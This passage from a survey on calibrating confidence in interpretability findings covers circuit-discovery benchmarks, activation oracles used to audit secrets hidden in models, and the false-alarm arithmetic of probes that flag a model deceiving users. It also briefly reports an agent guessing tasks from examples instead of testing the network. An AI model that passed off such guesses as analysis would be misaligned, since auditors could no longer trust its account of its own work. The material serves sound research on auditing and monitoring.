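| Method | CMD in GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | AUROC on the built-in circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Information flow routes, no intervention | 0.42 | 0.71 |
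| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Exact patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small but did worse than a random ranking on the network with the known circuit. This shows that an excellent faithfulness score on one network is a poor guide to whether the same method will find the right edges in another. It doesn't show that the faithful circuits in GPT-2 are wrong, because the two results come from different networks. Mueller and colleagues also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow.

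Later work has mostly improved scores on the faithfulness measures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. The strongest entries averaged several methods or discarded edges whose effect changed sign when the data were resampled. On IOI in GPT-2, the entries' best CMD was 0.02, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. No entry has a score for the network with the known circuit, so it is unclear whether the new circuits are any closer to the truth.

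The ranking of methods can also depend on the faithfulness measure. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), MAttr had a higher CPR than JuntaLearner over 12 combinations of model and task, mainly because MAttr's circuits overshot the full model. JuntaLearner did far better on CMD. Its total for 1 − CMD was 9.1 out of a possible 12, compared with 1.0 for MAttr.

### From built-in circuits to trained networks

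Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on large ones. This is plausible if the method fails because it can't handle a known circuit, but it can also fail because the networks are unusual. The team found that the InterpBench networks have very small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they met the requirements perfectly. That may explain why EAP, which relies on gradients, did badly, and it could do better on networks with ordinary gradients.

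Good results on InterpBench are also hard to extend to larger models. Each network performs one small task, whereas a language model performs many with the same components. The simplified IOI circuit has duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads but no backup heads, and the backup heads made the circuit in GPT-2 Small so hard to identify. Liu and Chen's planted pathways are more realistic but still artificial.

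The collection's 86 networks are also not all independent evidence. Tan and colleagues found that 48 of them have the same circuit as one of eight others. A researcher who calculates a track record from all 86 should cluster the networks that share a circuit, for the same reason as prompts that share a template.

A method's track record on networks with known, built-in circuits is most useful for lowering confidence. If only half of the circuits it scores at 0.95 are correct in these small, clean networks, 90% credence in a circuit with the same score in Llama would be hard to justify. Even if nearly all of them are correct, the test was easy, and the credence for Llama still depends on how similar it is to the test networks.

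### How confident to be in an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A researcher inserts activations from the target model into the oracle and asks it a question, such as which word the target is keeping secret. An auditor needs to know how likely the answer is to be right before acting on it, but the oracle doesn't provide a reliable indication of this.

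Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared ways of estimating this. They used 20 versions of each target model, each trained to keep a different word secret. With 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle, this gave 6,000 samples per oracle. The May 2026 version of the study tested six methods on two oracles based on Alibaba's Qwen models:

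| Source of the confidence | ECE, 8B oracle | ECE, 27B oracle | AUROC, 8B | AUROC, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the oracle gives to its answer | 25.5% | 13.1% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 5.7% | 10.3% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Number from 0 to 100 that the oracle states | 58.2% | 75.3% | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Acceptance rate in power sampling | 54.4% | 74.0% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
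| Agreement among 10 power-sampling runs | 26.3% | 39.0% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Agreement across strengths of the inserted activations | 40.4% | 50.1% | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Power sampling repeatedly proposes changes to an answer and accepts those to which the model assigns enough probability. The acceptance rate is a weak indicator of correctness because these oracles put nearly all their probability on one answer, right or wrong, so the sampler accepts almost every proposal.

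The 8B oracle was right about 41% of the time and the 27B oracle about 23%, but both nearly always stated a confidence close to 100%. The 27B oracle's stated confidence averaged 98.9% when it was wrong and 97.6% when it was right. Agreement among sampled answers was the best calibrated of the six confidence measures, but it depends on the temperature, which controls how random the samples are. The best temperature was 1.0 for the smaller oracle and 1.5 for the larger one, so a user needs some cases with known answers to choose the temperature.

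The October 2026 version covers four oracles and adds a forced choice among the 20 candidate words. This method discriminated best, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96 and an ECE between 7.8% and 13.1%. It also raised the accuracy of an oracle based on Gemma-2-9B from 22% to 59%. But it works only if the auditor has a list that includes the right answer, which is unlikely when the auditor is looking for an unknown goal or secret.

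The Gemma-2-9B oracle also shows that a confidence measure can have a low calibration error and still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probability of the answer had an ECE of 3.7%, better than the 9.0% for forced choice. But its AUROC was 0.67, and its Brier score of 0.162 was barely better than the 0.170 an auditor would get by giving every answer a confidence of 21.7%, the oracle's overall accuracy.

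Researchers can also use known answers to fit a rule that converts raw scores into better-calibrated ones. When Torrielli and colleagues fitted such a rule to half of the 8B oracle's samples, the ECE of the answer's probability on the other half fell from 25.8% to 1.8%. The same kind of rule reduced the ECE of the stated numbers from 57.9% to 0.9%, although those numbers hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

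This success didn't carry over to new words. A random split puts samples of the same secret word in both halves. When the team instead fitted the rule on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE of the answer's probability fell only from 17.2% to 12.8%, and that of the stated numbers was still 21.9%. An auditor looking for something new is also applying the rule to cases it wasn't fitted on. Some words are much easier for an oracle to read than others, so a track record on easy words overstates the oracle's reliability on hard ones.

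### Language models as circuit explainers

After a search finds a circuit, someone still has to work out what its components do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (June 2026) had language model agents do this for 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. For each component, the agent examines activations, proposes a role and writes code to test it with an intervention. If the proposal fails the test, the agent tries again, for up to three attempts in total.

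The original programs provided the answer key. The agent had to assign each component to one of five categories, describe its role and work out what task the whole circuit performed. Two language models graded the descriptions and the agent's answers about the task, and the lower grade counted.

| Model | Right category | Description score (0 to 1) | Right task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
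| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components belong to one category and an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test. In a sample that Khan and colleagues checked by hand, the three stronger models almost always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. They failed later, when their tests didn't cover the whole hypothesis or their code didn't run.

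The team then tried the three stronger models on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. Claude described 8 of the 10 components correctly and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini, which had been best at identifying the task on the built-in circuits, described only 1 correctly and got 7 wrong. It often mistook signals that correlate with the answer for causes. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, and newer models may do better. But confidence in Gemini's explanations based on its earlier record would have been far too high here.

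An agent can also reach the right answer without examining the mechanism. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent that ran on the same Claude model as their own agent but had no prescribed procedure. Both agents identified the task in 77% of cases, but Claude Code ran a causal test in only 15 of the 31. In 4 cases it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Its accuracy therefore partly reflects how easy the tasks are to guess, and would be a poor basis for trusting its account of an unfamiliar network.

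### Rare behaviours and false alarms

The share of correct alarms from a probe depends on how common the behaviour is, as well as on how accurate the probe is. Suppose a probe looks for signs that a model is deceiving a user. Its sensitivity is 90%, which means it flags 90% of the conversations with deception. Its specificity is 99%, so it correctly ignores 99% of the conversations without it. If deception occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, the expected results for 100,000 conversations are:

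| | Deception | No deception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are right, or about 8%. On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest conversations, about 99% of the same probe's alarms would be right. Researchers often use balanced test sets because rare behaviours provide few examples, so they should recalculate the share of correct alarms using the rate at which they expect the behaviour to occur in use. That rate may be very uncertain. If deception occurs in 1 of 100 conversations, 48% of the alarms are right, and if it occurs in 1 of 10,000, fewer than 1% are.

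An alarm that is right 8% of the time is still useful, since flagged conversations are about 80 times as likely as average to involve deception. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating such a low rate would take more than 3,300 honest conversations without a false alarm. It is easier to run a second test on the flagged conversations. If the second test is as accurate as the probe and its errors are independent, 89% of the conversations that both flag will involve deception. Two probes trained on the same activations probably make many of the same errors, so the second test should work differently, for example by having a person read the conversation.

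The same arithmetic applies to circuits, because most edges don't belong to them. Suppose a network has 260 edges and 18 of them form the circuit, roughly the typical sizes in the test by Tan and colleagues. A method with an AUROC of about 0.95 might find 88% of the true edges and wrongly include 12% of the others. It would return about 45 edges, but only 16 of them (35%) would belong to the circuit. A stricter cut-off would make the list more reliable but miss more of the true edges.

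### When the answer key is wrong

For trained networks, the best available substitute for a known answer is usually a published explanation. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, grades its search method by how well it recovers the published IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 Small. The method beat the older methods on IOI but did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than. Both published circuits failed Shi and colleagues' strict tests, so a method could score lower for finding a component that the original researchers missed.

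Even random mistakes in an answer key distort measured calibration. Suppose a researcher holds a set of claims at 95% confidence and is right about 95% of them, but a random 10% of the entries in the key are wrong. Scored against this key, only 86% of the claims (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10) will count as true, so the researcher will look overconfident by 9 points. Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. If the key and the new claims both come from the same flawed ablation code, the same wrong heads will appear in both, and the researcher will look better calibrated than they are.

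*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with published ones for six tasks and found problems with some of the published ones. One study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. In a further check on 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label might still fit indirect object identification (IOI) prompts better than general text, so the disagreement may partly be about which inputs the label covers.

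The model being tested can also have memorized a published answer key. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, which could list the heads of the IOI circuit and their roles from memory. To see whether the agent relied on that memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled values into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so the agent was using the experiments at least to some extent. At lower levels its accuracy barely changed, which could reflect either memory or an ability to interpret the results despite the noise. Khan and colleagues left the two IOI networks out of their benchmark because of this risk of memorization.

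Researchers who suspect errors in an answer key tend to re-examine the cases where it disagrees with their system. Correcting those cases can raise the system's score but not lower it, and this review misses any cases where the key and the system may agree on a wrong answer. A fairer check would have reviewers re-examine a random sample of all the cases without seeing the key's or the system's answers.

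## Updating and recording confidence as evidence accumulates

Evidence about a network usually arrives over months or years, from different experiments and different teams. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each result should change a researcher's credence. It is simplest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is:

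new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A factor above 1 raises the credence and a factor below 1 lowers it.

### A dated record for one claim

Suppose a team thinks that a certain attention head carries the information that a sentence's subject is plural, and that the model uses this to choose "are" over "is". The team keeps this record, in which all the numbers are invented:

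| Date | Entry | Probability if true | Probability if false | Bayes factor | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Starting credence | | | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 16 March | Ablating the head leads to more wrong verbs | 80% | 40% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 6 April | Patching in the head's output from a plural sentence changes "is" to "are" | 75% | 15% | 5 | 5 to 2 | 71% |
| 11 May | The patch also works on new sentence templates | 80% | 20% | 4 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
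| 22 June | A second team fails to replicate the patching result | 25% | 75% | 1/3 | 10 to 3 | 77% |

The starting credence could come from the team's track record. For instance, it could be 20% if one in five of the team's earlier claims of this kind held up. The probabilities in the middle columns are judgements, unless the team has tried the same tests on networks with known mechanisms.

The team should write these probabilities down before each experiment, so that the result can't influence them. An experiment can support a claim only if some other outcome would have counted against it, and the same probabilities determine by how much. If the patch had failed in April, the factor would have been 25%/85%, or 0.29, and the credence would have fallen from 33% to 13%.

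The failed replication in June lowers the credence by only 14 points because a replication can fail even when the claim is true, for example through a difference in the code. The team estimated a 25% chance of failure if the claim is true.

### Results that overlap

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the results are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Suppose the ablation and the first patching experiment used the same prompts, and any head that passes the patching test also passes the ablation test. The probability of both results is then the probability of the patching result, which is 75% if the claim is true and 15% if it is false, so their combined factor is 5 instead of 10. The odds in May should have been 1/4 × 5 × 4, or 5 to 1, which is a credence of 83% instead of 91%. After the failed replication, the credence is 63% instead of 77%.

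Results can also overlap because they depend on the same code. Suppose someone discovers in July that the team's patching program changed the whole layer instead of one head. The April and May results then get a factor of 1, since they are no longer evidence about this head. The ablation used a different program, so its factor of 2 counts again. With the failed replication, the odds are 1/4 × 2 × 1/3, or 1 to 6, and the credence is 14%. The team can work this out in a minute if the record lists the prompts and code behind each entry, but couldn't work it out from the 77% alone.

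### Explanations that predict the same results

If two explanations predict a result equally well, the Bayes factor between them is 1. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examines this problem for attention heads. Even if a head is necessary for a behaviour, a probe can decode the relevant information from it, and restoring it undoes the damage from ablation, these findings don't establish that the head has the role researchers assign to it.

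A head might represent the result of a calculation, or it might relay an input that a later layer needs. If the head would pass each of three tests 90% of the time under either explanation, a researcher who started with equal credence in both should still have equal credence after all three. The study calls for interventions matched to the claimed role. If the head passes such a test 80% of the time when it represents the result and 20% of the time when it relays an input, a success has a Bayes factor of 4 and raises the researcher's credence in the first explanation from 50% to 80%.

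The true explanation may be one that nobody has proposed. Suppose a researcher considers only explanations A and B, with equal credence, and then sees a result that had a probability of 2% under A and 0.1% under B. The credence in A rises to 95%. But the result was very unlikely under both, which suggests that the researcher is missing an explanation. If the researcher had reserved 10% for unknown explanations and guessed that the result had a 5% chance under them, the credence in A would be only 62%, and the unknown explanations would have 35%.

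The 5% is a guess, since nobody can calculate what an unknown explanation predicts. The researcher could instead keep the reserve at 10% and divide the other 90% between A and B, which gives A 86%. This is simpler, but the reserve never grows, even when every known explanation fails.

### E-values

People with different starting credences will reach different conclusions from the same Bayes factors. An e-value needs no starting credence because it measures only the evidence against one hypothesis, usually the null hypothesis that there is no effect of interest. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines it as a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20. The imaginary wealth in Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting method is an e-value.

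If the null hypothesis is that patching a head changes the model's answer on at most 20% of prompts, an e-value can start at 1 and be multiplied by 2 every time the answer changes and by 0.75 every time it doesn't. This e-value is valid because the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1 if the true rate is 20%. If the answer changes on 7 of 12 prompts, the e-value is 2⁷ × 0.75⁵, or about 30.

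Like a p-value, an e-value doesn't give the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A small e-value isn't evidence for the null hypothesis either. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) points out that a statistic that always equals 1 is a valid e-value, though it will never detect anything.

A large e-value against a hypothesis also may not show which alternative is true. Chugg and colleagues give the example of a string of supposedly random bits that a zip program compresses. Saving ten bits corresponds to an e-value of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is strong evidence that the bits aren't random. But it isn't a reason to think they came from the peculiar distribution for which zip is the ideal code. Similarly, an e-value against "this head has no effect" is not evidence for "this head copies names".

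### Combining e-values across studies

If independent studies test the same null hypothesis, the product of their e-values is also an e-value. This remains true when researchers see the results of one study before deciding whether to run the next. Ordinary p-values don't allow this. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial of 50 patients with a p-value of 0.10, after which a boss who is optimistic about the result pays for 30 more. Neither pooling the data nor combining the two p-values with a standard formula gives a valid result, because the 30 patients were added only in response to the first outcome.

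When the studies may overlap in unknown ways, researchers can average the e-values instead of multiplying them. Suppose two experiments on the same attention head give e-values of 30 and 4. If each used fresh prompts, the combined e-value is 120. If they shared prompts, the average is 17, which is below the usual threshold of 20. Researchers can't combine Bayes factors without knowing how the results depend on each other.

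The requirement that all studies test the same null hypothesis is hard to meet. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that medical studies rarely test identical null hypotheses, because the patients or the outcome measures differ. In interpretability, "ablating this head has no effect" is a different hypothesis for each model, set of prompts and type of ablation.

A large product of e-values also doesn't show that the effect exists in every study. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (2026) combines two independent studies of depression and screen use from different countries. For television, the product was 101,186, but the first study's e-value was 0.798, which is no evidence of an association. All of the evidence came from the second study, whose e-value must have been about 127,000. The product is valid evidence against the hypothesis that television has no association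 with depression in either study, but a reader could easily mistake it for confirmation from both.

### What a meta-analysis requires

A meta-analysis usually combines estimates of an effect's size, not just the evidence that an effect exists. The simplest method weights each study by 1 divided by its squared standard error. If one study estimates an effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, and another estimates 0.20 with a standard error of 0.05, the weights are 100 and 400. The combined estimate is (100 × 0.30 + 400 × 0.20)/500, or 0.22, with a standard error of 0.045.

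A meta-analysis needs a standard error from each study, which many circuit papers don't report. The studies also need to estimate the same quantity. For example, the IOI circuit's faithfulness depends heavily on the kind of ablation, so an average over two kinds wouldn't describe the circuit under either. When studies differ less drastically, such as in their choice of templates, a meta-analysis can still be useful if it reports how much the effect varies between them.

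The analysis should also include studies that found no effect. If ten teams test a head that has no effect and only the team that found one by chance publishes, the published average will be wrong no matter how carefully it is calculated. A running meta-analysis makes such gaps easier to avoid. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) uses e-values to combine clinical trials while they are still in progress, so a trial counts from its first results rather than from publication.

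### A proposal for continuous review

Interpretability researchers have no central place to look for critiques, replications and negative results. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that these often appear only in blog comments, social media threads or chat servers. For example, someone who reads only the IOI circuit paper would miss a comment on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who tested the circuit with a different method, causal scrubbing, and recovered only fractions of the original logit differences.

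Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for continuous review to supplement peer review. Researchers could post results too small for a paper, comment on a single plot, or continue an experiment someone else had abandoned. Over time, the community would turn the lessons into guidelines and revise them as new evidence came in.

The platform would also record what each claim depends on. A user could click on "this head carries number information" and see that it depends on a patching experiment, which depends on a particular program and set of prompts. Other users could mark a link as weak, add a missing assumption, or copy the dependency graph and make their own version. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark every claim that depends on it as doubtful and alert the people who follow those claims.

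Huang found that a program meant to ablate single heads did something else, which shows how useful these alerts could be. At present, a reader of an affected paper would learn of the error only by chance. But the alerts work only if someone has recorded the dependency, and researchers are most likely to omit assumptions they never thought to question. Lan and colleagues accept that no graph will be complete and describe the graphs as an aid to discussion.

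All this is an untested proposal. Lan and colleagues have not yet gathered users for the platform, and they say nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice. They hope that portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions will persuade researchers to take part, but replication work currently brings little prestige, and it is unclear whether a new website can change that.

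### Soft logic and scorecards

Lan and colleagues suggest scoring claims with probabilistic soft logic (PSL), in which every statement has a truth value between 0 and 1. A user writes weighted rules, such as "if removing an edge barely affects performance, the edge is removable". A program then looks for the truth values that violate the rules as little as possible. It can also learn the weights from data.

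Their example is the claim that a circuit is minimal, meaning it contains no unnecessary edges. The program would take as inputs the list of edges, the circuit's size, whether the circuit performs the task well enough, and how much removing each edge reduces performance. It would then infer how critical each edge is and how close the circuit is to minimal, and convert the answer into a grade from A to E. The example defines these quantities but doesn't apply them to a real circuit.

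A truth value of 0.7 for "this circuit is minimal" measures how close the claim is to being fully true, not the probability that it is true. We might know for certain that a circuit has a few superfluous edges, in which case "minimal" is roughly true and no uncertainty remains. Soft truth values also combine differently from probabilities. If two independent claims each have a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true is 0.49. In PSL, two statements with truth values of 0.7 have a joint truth value of 0.7 + 0.7 − 1, or 0.4. Lan and colleagues write that PSL produces calibrated confidence, but the method doesn't guarantee this, and someone would have to compare its scores with known answers to establish it.

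The same paper also presents a simpler tool, in which a language model reads an explanation of a circuit and checks whether it provides evidence on ten points. A toy explanation of the IOI circuit passed eight of the ten checks, including those for sufficiency, necessity, causal tests and comparison with a null model. It failed on stability across random seeds and on whether the search had explored ties when deciding which edge to remove.

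The scorecard helps find missing tests, but it checks what the text contains, not whether the evidence is sound. One of the eight ticks is for claiming that the circuit is minimal, whether or not that is true. The published IOI circuit failed when Shi and colleagues tested it for unnecessary edges.

Counting the checks a study passes would also be misleading, because a study can score well despite a fatal flaw. Lan and colleagues give another example, an imagined audit of a model that detects heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The data, the baselines and a small reproduction all pass, but the study has measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors switch to the logit difference, several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect, and the main claim no longer holds.

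### How medicine grades evidence

Lan and colleagues cite medicine's GRADE system as a precedent. GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Reviewers use it to rate all the evidence on one outcome, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, as high, moderate, low or very low in certainty. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons, each of which has a rough equivalent in interpretability:

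| Reason to lower the rating | Possible equivalent for a claim about a network |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The team chose the heads and measured their effects on the same prompts |
| Inconsistency | Results differ between templates or teams |
| Indirectness | The experiments used a different model or kind of prompt from the claim |
| Imprecision | The interval is too wide to tell a large effect from a negligible one |
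| Publication bias | Failed searches probably went unreported |

They can also raise the rating, for example if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

GRADE leaves a lot to judgement, but reviewers have to give a reason for each change in rating, so a reader can see where any disagreement lies. In the invented record, the evidence comes from interventions, so it might start at high and drop to moderate after the failed replication. "Moderate" doesn't correspond to 77% or any other number.

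Interpretability can't adopt medicine's rating system unchanged. Medical researchers have long experience of when randomised trials and observational studies mislead, which gives them a reason to start the two at different ratings. Nobody has comparable evidence for ranking patching methods. Even a flawless patching experiment can fail to single out one explanation, so an interpretability version would need a sixth reason for lowering a rating, which is that known rival explanations predict the same results.

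### Language models as weighers of evidence

There are far too many claims for people to check them all, so Lan and colleagues want language models to help. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) similarly propose using language models instead of a panel of human experts to estimate the probabilities in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. They do this partly so that others can repeat the process, although a repeatable estimate can still be wrong.

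In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues tested how well models revise their beliefs about hypotheses from three areas of biology. One example is the hypothesis that a certain drug makes a gene more active in a certain type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 related experimental results and had to state the probability that a direct test supported the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses were true.

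Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a random true hypothesis above a random false one about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively. But their probabilities were generally too low, and their Brier scores were no better than if they had always answered 50%.

Igoe and colleagues also measured each update in decibans, which are 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. On this scale, you add updates instead of multiplying them. The three positive results in the invented record are about 3, 7 and 6 decibans. Adding these to the starting odds of 1 to 4, which are −6 decibans, gives a total of 10, or odds of 10 to 1.

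All the models updated too strongly on the evidence. The most extreme was Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B when it answered without first reasoning in text. Its updates, measured in decibans, should have been only 0.13 times as large, so when it multiplied the odds by 100, it should have multiplied them by about 1.8. After Igoe and colleagues trained the model on examples with known answers, this ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.89, close to the ideal of 1.

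The order of the evidence also mattered, although under Bayes' rule it shouldn't. One of the trained models gave early results slightly too much weight. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found a larger problem in models deciding whether to convict a defendant. Weak evidence of guilt should never lower the probability of conviction, but it lowered it sharply when it followed strong evidence, even if the prompt told the models to use Bayesian updating.

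It helps to ask the model about each result in a separate conversation and multiply the factors in ordinary code. This removes the effect of order but not the overreaction, and someone still has to check for overlapping results.

The biology results may not carry over to interpretability. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of their areas and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed reasonably calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to rank the hypotheses. Even the calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in every area were true. Within interpretability, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which covers the same 186 claims that Joshi and colleagues rated, reports that the language models' agreement on their confidence in the ratings was only 0.11, where 0 is chance.

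Yu, Feng and colleagues introduced EpiCompass in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (November 2026). The system keeps a record much like the one above for an AI agent that does experiments. After each experiment, it labels the result as supporting, conflicting with or neutral towards each hypothesis so far. A language model then assigns credences to the hypotheses, and the agent reviews the whole record before it submits an answer.

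The agents had to discover altered laws of physics or the rate law of a chemical reaction. With the model Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, EpiCompass raised accuracy on the main physics test from 46.6% to 60.9%. The share of runs in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. The credences account for only part of the accuracy gain, since accuracy on the physics test was 57.7% without the belief updates. On the chemistry test, removing the updates lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 67.9%.

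These results suggest that keeping a record helps an agent reach the right answer. Yu and colleagues scored the final answers and not the credences, so the results don't show that a credence of 80% in EpiCompass is right 80% of the time. The credences also only compare the hypotheses proposed so far. They add up to 100% over those hypotheses, so if there is only one, it gets 100%. EpiCompass records unexplained observations and unexplored directions, but it assigns them no probability.

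### Whether standards are premature and scores too precise

One objection to Lan and colleagues' proposal is that interpretability is too young for standards, because methods change quickly and formal rules could discourage new ideas or lead reviewers to reject good work for failing an arbitrary test. Lan and colleagues reply that they want to start drafting guidelines that cover only minimal requirements now, not enforce a finished set. They also argue that general methods such as activation patching will last, just as good programming practice has outlasted many programming tools.

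The objection is convincing against fixed thresholds, such as Méloux and colleagues' tentative minimum for the overlap between circuits, which is unfair to small circuits. It is much weaker against keeping records. Writing down the prompts, code and expected results doesn't restrict anyone's choice of method, and it is harder to do years later, when people have forgotten the details.

Another objection is that numerical scores look more precise than they are. Engineers have faced this problem with safety cases for years. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes several methods that assign numbers to the parts of an argument and use them to calculate confidence in its conclusion. *Safe AI* (2022) warns that such methods can give implausible results.

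Barrett and colleagues estimated their confidence in a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, which had seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only 48%. These figures assume that the components are independent, and several separate arguments for the same conclusion would raise confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the numbers are hard to justify but that estimating them improves the argument.

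Lan and colleagues answer that scores would only be suggestions and that people would make the final judgement. That may not be enough, because busy readers tend to remember the number and forget the caveats. A better safeguard is to show how much the number depends on the inputs. In the invented record, the credence was 91% in May. If all three Bayes factors were too high by a factor of 2, the odds would be 1.25 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, and the credence would be 56%. If all three were too low by the same factor, the credence would be 99%. Errors of this size are easy to make when the factors come from judgement, so the May entry should give a range of 56% to 99% next to the 91%.

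## Published findings whose standing changed on re-examination

Few teams keep a dated record of their confidence in a claim, but readers can approximate one from a series of papers on that claim. The disputes below show which parts of a finding lost support and whether a careful reader could have predicted the revision.

### How small networks combine rearrangements

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. This system is a mathematical group called S5. Researchers train small networks with a single hidden layer to predict the result of combining two rearrangements. This task should be an easy case for interpretability because it has only 14,400 possible inputs and the mathematics is well understood.

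**February 2023.** Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with the matrix for every possible answer. A 12-hour clock works the same way. To add 7 and 8, a network could store each hour as a rotation of 30 degrees, combine the two rotations, and give each candidate answer c the score

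2 cos(30° × (7 + 8 − c))

The score is 2 for the right answer, 3 o'clock, and 1.73 for 2 and 4 o'clock.

The researchers had four kinds of evidence. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits, and keeping only that part of the logits reduced the error on test data by 70%. The input and output weights consisted almost entirely of entries from the same matrices. The researchers also reported finding the matrix products in the hidden layer. Finally, ablating the parts that the algorithm needs destroyed the network's performance.

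In December 2023, Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron helps answer a simple question, such as whether object 1 ends up in position 5. One input determines where object 1 goes in the first step, and the other determines which position moves to position 5 in the second step. The neuron assigns a number to every position and subtracts the number for one of these two positions from the number for the other, so the difference is zero exactly when the positions match. A neuron outputs only positive differences, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects mismatches that give negative ones. The answers to 25 such questions identify the combined rearrangement.

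This is called a coset circuit, because a coset is a set of rearrangements that share a feature of this kind. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on rearrangements of five objects (S5) and 100 on rearrangements of six. More than 99.2% of the neurons showed the coset pattern to some degree, and removing the others left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

"Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" reports finding no matrix products in the hidden layer, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number that records whether a permutation is odd or even. It also shows that a coset circuit would produce the same pattern in the logits, so the earlier 84.8% measurement, though correct, no longer favours matrix multiplication over cosets.

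In October 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. The matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors. The most common type of matrix in S5 shuffles five evenly spaced vectors, and a complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs. Every neuron in such a circuit has both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, and any neuron with both patterns fits the new description.

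The new account also explains a puzzling result from 2023, that networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The less common type needs a set of at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

By the end of 2024, the observations about single neurons had gained support. The claim that the hidden layer multiplies matrices had lost most of its support, and the coset account was incomplete as a description of the whole network. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), a theoretical study of how networks learn longer versions of the task, derived a structure essentially equivalent to the one Wu and colleagues had observed.

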